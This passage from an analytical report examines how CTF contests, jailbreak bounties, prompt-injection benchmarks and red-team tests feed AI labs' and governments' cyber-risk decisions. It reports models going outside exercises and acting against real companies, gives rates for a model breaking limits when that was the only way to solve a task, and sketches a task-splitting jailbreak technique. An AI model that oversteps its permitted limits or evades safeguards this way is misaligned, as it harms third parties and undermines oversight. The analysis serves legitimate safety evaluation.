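Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. The original instructions hadn't specified which systems were off limits. In replays, the model acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record showing an established business left the rate at 67%, while a notice that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, with most of the remaining actions limited to reading. A direct message from the operator stopped the behaviour completely.

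Telling a model that nothing in an exercise is real can help measure its ability, because a model that thinks its actions are harmless is less likely to hold back. But this is a serious problem when measuring whether the model will behave safely, since it may act differently when it thinks there are real victims. Designers also can't assume that the statement will affect every model the same way.

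Anthropic later recreated the situation in a CTF that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The comparison suggests that the newer models are safer. The absolute rates mean little, however, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model believed, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

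A perfectly safe test has to be a simulation, which a capable model may recognize, while a test on real systems could hurt people. Clear limits in the instructions would help, but their effect fades. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when reminded of the limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when reminded three steps earlier. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how outsiders judge these incidents, and it has engaged the evaluator METR to investigate them independently.

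### Attacks by criminals and states

Deliberate attacks offer a different check on contest results, because the attackers choose their own tools and targets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two cases from 2025 that Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a group backed by the Chinese state used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale attack run mostly by AI.

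CTFs gave some warning of the spying campaign. By March 2025, agents could solve about half of the challenges that took people an hour, which suggested that they could do many separate steps of an attack. Jailbreaking contests had shown that people could persuade a model to ignore its restrictions, and the extortionist used a cover story. The DARPA contest's final had shown that automated systems could find real flaws in widely used software.

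Tests that required an AI to do everything were less useful as a warning. Claude Opus 4.6, a model released after the spying campaign, failed all ten attempts at AISI's 32-step range. The spies didn't need a model that could pass such a test, because people chose the targets and did the remaining 10–20% of the work. RAND's trial also gave too little warning, since a low-skilled criminal with an agent had already attacked 17 organisations in the year the trial began. That case supports the view that the trial's result was weak in large part because it used chatbots.

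These reports have no comparison group. The 80–90% figure is a share of the work and doesn't measure uplift, because the same spies might have broken into many of the same organisations without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, influence operations and biology. A company can report only the misuse it notices on its own service, and it can't see what people do with downloaded models. The cases are therefore a lower bound on misuse, as a solved challenge is a lower bound on ability.

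Counts of recorded software flaws cover much more of the field, and attackers are known to exploit only a small share of those flaws. The danger can grow even if that share stays the same. As a hypothetical example, if attackers exploited 1.4% of recorded flaws and AI helped double the number recorded in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400.

Most discovered flaws don't lead to known attacks, so the number of flaws an AI finds in a contest will greatly overstate the number of attacks to expect. Counts of exploited flaws are also limited, because attackers may exploit this year's flaws next year, and a flaw used once counts the same as one used against thousands of companies.

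### From a CTF score to an amount of money

Some researchers try to estimate risk directly from test scores. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the harm without AI, then asked how each factor, from the number of attackers to the damage, would change if an AI reached a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts answered this question for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

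The models connect these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each uncertain quantity depends on the quantities leading to it. To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, 20% of attempts get into the victim's network, 25% of those cause damage, and each damaging attack costs $100,000. The expected harm is $5 million a year.

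Now an AI model gets a high CTF score. Experts think there is a 60% chance that its skill carries over to real networks. If it does, attackers will get in 50% of the time, and if it doesn't, they will still get in 20% of the time. The new chance of getting in is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

and expected harm rises to $9.5 million. Suppose that the same model then breaks into a real company during a test, and that the experts consider such an incident three times as likely if the skill carries over as if it doesn't. The odds that it does rise from 60:40 to 180:40, or about 82%. The chance of getting in becomes about 45%, and expected harm about $11 million.

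Much of the result depends on judgements that can't be derived from the CTF score. If one expert had put the initial chance that the skill carries over at 30% and another at 90%, the $9.5 million estimate would have become a range of about $7 million to $12 million. If they had also disagreed about whether AI would leave the number of attempts at 1,000 or raise it to 5,000, the top of the range would have been nearly $59 million. The example also assumes that AI helps only with breaking in, but a model that is good at that will probably help with the later stages too.

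The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted also disagreed most about such numbers. They disagreed more when the test tasks were harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The study's results indicated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios but did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

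Language models played the experts to cover all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts disagreed less than the real ones and gave lower estimates of total risk, especially at high levels of AI ability. Their closer agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, since language models may share the same errors.

The network can use evidence besides benchmark scores. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding red-team results and information about attackers, and they work through the structure for phishing. This could correct one of the main weaknesses of relying on Cybench. ARTEMIS and CyAgent had nearly the same Cybench score with GPT-5, so a model based on that score alone would give them almost the same risk, although one did nearly three times as well on a live network. Such a model's estimate also can't rise once an AI solves every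 Cybench task, even if its successors are much more capable.

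## How laboratories and governments have used contest results

By April 2026, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview 35 of the 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in Cybench, and the model had solved every one in all ten attempts. In the model's system card, Anthropic writes that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the strongest models and that it may stop reporting CTF results altogether. By then, companies and governments were also using contest results to defend safeguards, build new tests and decide who could use a model.

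### Safety thresholds after the puzzles

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required the company to decide whether each model needed a set level of protection. Anthropic therefore considered whether each test could rule a dangerous ability in or out. The current version gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk. This suits the evidence better, since a poor CTF score could never rule an ability out, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic acknowledges that its judgements now depend more on subjective impressions because the model scores at or near the maximum on many of the objectively scored tests.

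Anthropic sets its cyber thresholds in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives real help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations alone and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though closer to Tier 2 than before, and said it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. In April it had reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Both statements can be true if "novel" means a new kind of attack rather than a newly found flaw, but the card's cyber chapter gives no score that marks the boundary.

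The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also define dangerous cyber ability by what attackers could do with a model, not by a CTF score. Under such definitions, a contest result is one piece of evidence for a judgement, so companies and institutes have been able to replace the tests without changing the thresholds. AISI has built progressively harder evaluations since 2023, and Anthropic's recent system cards show how quickly a replacement test can stop being informative.

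| Test | Task | Best result in the two cards | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve CTF puzzles | 100% (Mythos Preview) | No longer reported |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in real software | 83% (Mythos Preview) | Retired as saturated |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working attacks | 98% (Mythos 5.1) | Reported, nearly saturated |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 54% of runs (Mythos 5.1) | Reported |

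In April Anthropic recommended CyberGym as a better reflection of ability than CTFs, but it retired the test less than five months later. The newer tests still use flags, and the main change is that models now capture them by exploiting flaws that real software once had. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each attack, and ExploitGym, whose results Anthropic also reports, hides a secret string that the model has to steal.

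That makes the tests more realistic, but their percentages still need careful interpretation. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defences. In April almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials provided far fewer than 250 separate demonstrations of skill. Anthropic noticed this and ran a version without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did best. In ExploitGym, the model under test also judges whether its own attack used the intended flaw, which would be easy to improve.

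In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic infers too much from range results. Outside testers ran an early snapshot of the model on several ranges. Anthropic rightly calls their results a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. But the card then describes the size of the improvement as "bounded by" the model's failure on a range that simulated industrial systems, and a failure can't set that bound. A newer version later completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs.

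Reflection put even more weight on modest CTF results when it released Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model solved 9 of 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones in a private set of 50, but not the single expert challenge. In separate tests by Irregular, it completed none of the long attack scenarios. Reflection rated the cyber risk "Limited". It acknowledges that its harness wasn't tuned for hacking and that a better one could raise the scores materially, but says Beam is too far from being an autonomous attacker for this to change the rating.

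That conclusion needs stronger evidence for a downloadable model than for one a company runs on its own servers. Anybody can build a better harness for Beam or train it further, and Reflection can't withdraw it. Reflection also makes a better argument, based on comparing Beam with other downloadable models on the same challenges in the same harness. Several performed at a similar level, so releasing Beam probably added little to what attackers already had.

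Mythos 5.1 also scored within the range for Tier 2 on a simulated influence campaign. A version without the usual safety training ran fake accounts for several simulated weeks and earned 29.5 and 28.5 points out of 32 in two scenarios. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the score was near the test's ceiling and Claude simulated the targets. It was right not to infer that the model can persuade people. Tier 2 requires both running a campaign and winning people's trust, and this test measures only the first. Even a perfect score therefore couldn't show that a model has reached Tier 2, though a low score could help rule it out. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test.

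CTF exercises have changed an official risk rating through unplanned incidents rather than scores. After Claude models left their exercises and attacked real companies in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but that the incidents had made it less certain.

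### Bounty results as evidence for a safeguard

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards against CBRN misuse. Its policy required them to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that they did, and much of its evidence from human testing comes from the public jailbreak challenge held in February 2025.

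The four successful teams each needed an estimated 33 hours or more to answer all eight questions by any method, and the average was 50 hours. Anthropic presents these hours as evidence that finding a universal jailbreak takes substantial effort. But HackerOne credits only one of the four teams with a universal jailbreak, and another was borderline, so the evidence for that claim comes from one or two cases. Anthropic also used the 50-hour average to judge its bounty, which then paid up to $26,000, and calculated that a skilled winner would earn $520 an hour.

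Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the answers worse. The winning answers earned about 70% as many points for detail as those of a model without safeguards. But as the company says, participants probably stopped improving an answer once it passed. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded model's, 4.8 points to 4.4, although the report describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a criminal could get only poor instructions.

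A larger problem is that participants in the challenge attacked an earlier system than the one Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and were meant to wrongly block fewer requests, and the company warns that they might be easier to beat. The challenge questions were about chemical weapons, while the automated tests of the new classifiers focused on biology.

Anthropic tried to compare its earlier and new classifiers by replaying attacks from its first bounty. The earlier classifiers blocked 93.1% of the attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%. This shows progress against known attacks, but attackers who adapt can succeed much more often, as they did in LLMail-Inject.

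Anthropic also ran a new bounty on updated classifiers before deploying them, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. According to the safeguards report, this bounty and other tests uncovered several working jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer answers, and Anthropic had effective fixes. The public version doesn't give the number of participants or hours, so readers can't calculate the rate at which testers found jailbreaks.

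Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would notice and fix the weakness. No contest can support that estimate, which depends on how often people publish jailbreaks and how quickly the company reacts. But the overall argument is reasonable because it doesn't require the classifiers to be unbreakable.

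The September 2026 card makes the stronger claim that jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours on them and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this result rules out only rates higher than about one universal jailbreak per 25 hours of searching. If finding one took 50 hours on average, as clearing the 2025 challenge did, a 74-hour search would find nothing 23% of the time.

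Other tests support the claim, including more than 6,700 prompts from the company 10a Labs and an automated attacker from Gray Swan. But Trajectory Labs obtained four working exploits by splitting tasks into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the decisive steps, so the evidence supports "difficult" better than "extremely difficult". Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, but it reports no comparison that tests this.

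OpenAI's system cards present its biology bounties only as a way to find and fix jailbreaks, which doesn't require drawing conclusions from repeated failed attempts. A bounty can serve that purpose even if the company never publishes the results, but the existence of an unreported bounty isn't evidence that the safeguard works.

### Contest attacks as test data

Contest data may have influenced safety work more than contest rankings have. The organisers of the 2025 agent contest turned its best attacks into a benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* introduces that benchmark, and AISI lists the paper among its own research.

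CAISI and AISI received data from the indirect prompt injection contest, including participants' attack strategies. CAISI plans to use the data to advise on the design of future contests and to improve its own measurements of AI security. It had already compared agents in an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found the DeepSeek models easier to hijack than leading US models. Both planned uses stay close to what the contest supports, because neither treats the success rate as the chance of a real attack.

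In its September card, Anthropic reports results from a regular test built from contest attacks. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its contests in the first half of 2026, choosing ones that worked on many models. Models that entrants had attacked directly tend to do worse on such a test, because entrants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic stopped reporting results for those models. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures only whether attacks from earlier contests work on a new model. People who attack the new model directly will probably find better ones.

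On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, and 0.3% of the time in coding tasks. Among models from other companies, the best result was 9.2%. The same card reports a test in which a newer version of Gray Swan's Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 38 of them, and in 36 with Anthropic's extra protections switched on.

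The two tests used different scenarios. Gray Swan had also trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it attacked, so few real attackers would do as well. Without the extra protections, every successful attack came after a filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers' requests go to that model in the same circumstances, so the product has this weakness. Anyone who saw only the 0.3% would think coding agents were nearly safe. Anthropic reports both sets of results and warns in the card that tests with fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

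Reflection's Beam report suggests that Arena tests are becoming a standard part of a new model's documentation. It presents them under third-party assurance, beside results from Shade. The report cautions against comparing models on Shade's injection tests because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude. An attacker trained on one company's models could make another company's models look safer.

Reflection also reports a CTF exercise that tests conduct instead of skill. Beam stayed within the permitted limits in all five runs when it could solve the exercise that way, but broke them in four out of five runs when the only solution lay outside them. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern resembles Anthropic's incidents, in which some models went outside an exercise after failing to reach the intended target.

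### Decisions about who gets a model

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, mainly on the evidence of the model's work on real software. The company cited the model's ability to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, and feared that general access would help attackers. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Contest-style tests played little part in the decision because the model had saturated nearly all of them. The range results supported the decision by showing that the model could link many steps into a complete attack.

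This inference was sound because Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could find and exploit flaws that nobody had planted, and it had direct examples of it doing so. Anthropic didn't need to know how often the model would succeed against a well-defended company, since giving everyone access would have let criminals use the model to find flaws before anyone could repair them.

Some outsiders thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, partly because of how they read the test results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some published comparisons used an early version of the model, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Partners received a much stronger version. Models also scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the comparison, which hid the stronger version's lead in developing attacks. Outside testers' cyber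 range results in the system card also came from an early snapshot, so they may have understated the released model's ability.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The case for wider access therefore depended on how well the new safeguards worked.

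On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the order. Public accounts do not mention any contest result or range score as a reason for the order.

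A working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show how much the attacker gains. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a critic who argues that the prompts in one such jailbreak worked because they were defensive requests, the kind programmers make when finding and fixing flaws. On this view, a model that refused them would be worse at repairing software. Willison worries that officials without technical training, after months of hearing about models that can "craft cyber attacks", were ready to ban tools that defenders need.

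If the critic is right about the prompts, the government concluded too much from one success. But the White House's report on the jailbreak isn't public. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Other outsiders can't check whether the jailbreak gave people more help than they could have got from a model already on sale, which is the comparison that matters for an export control.

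Both models returned on 1 July. Poireault reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the weakness the government had found. Like the replayed bounty attacks, it is weak evidence about techniques not yet invented, so it can't show that the safeguard as a whole had become hard to beat.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing models before release. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a CTF score or a range result could now delay a model. Anthropic still separates the two kinds of access, offering the less restricted version only to organisations that apply through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life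 sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Contests as public policy

Governments have also supported contests to change what companies do. In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI developers would submit their models to a public test at DEF CON. That August, more than 2,000 people spent 50-minute sessions trying to make models from eight companies misbehave. The White House wanted researchers and the public to learn about the models' effects, and it wanted developers to fix the problems people found.

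The event suited those aims because a large and varied crowd can find problems that a company's own staff miss. Its short sessions made it a poor way to estimate catastrophic risk. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. The contest may have made such testing more familiar, but it can't have been a major reason for the order, because the White House had already secured promises of red teaming from several companies that July. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

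DARPA required all seven finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day it announced the winners. DARPA also promised to publish the competition's challenges and data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final.

DARPA and its partner agency for health research then added $1.4 million in prizes, about a sixth of what the top three teams won, for teams that built the technology into software used by critical infrastructure. The agencies were right to treat adoption as a separate problem, because a contest that rewards good patches can't make hospitals install them.

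The agency's director said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". The contest supports only the narrower claim that automated systems can find and repair many flaws quickly and cheaply. It didn't include attackers, who can download the same open-source tools. Whether defenders gain an edge depends on how fast they install repairs, which the contest didn't measure. Anthropic also went beyond its evidence when it concluded, after its 2025 hacking contests, that AI would make things harder for defenders in the near term, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once. That may be true, but most of its evidence came from puzzles that nobody was defending.

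Prediction tournaments have played a much smaller part. The public reasons for the decisions described above don't include any tournament's estimate of catastrophe. A safety policy needs a trigger that somebody can observe, and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 isn't one. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer when it asked worried and sceptical forecasters how their estimates of the risk would change if models were found to be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. A company or government could adopt such a finding as a threshold, knowing in advance how much each group thought it would raise the risk.
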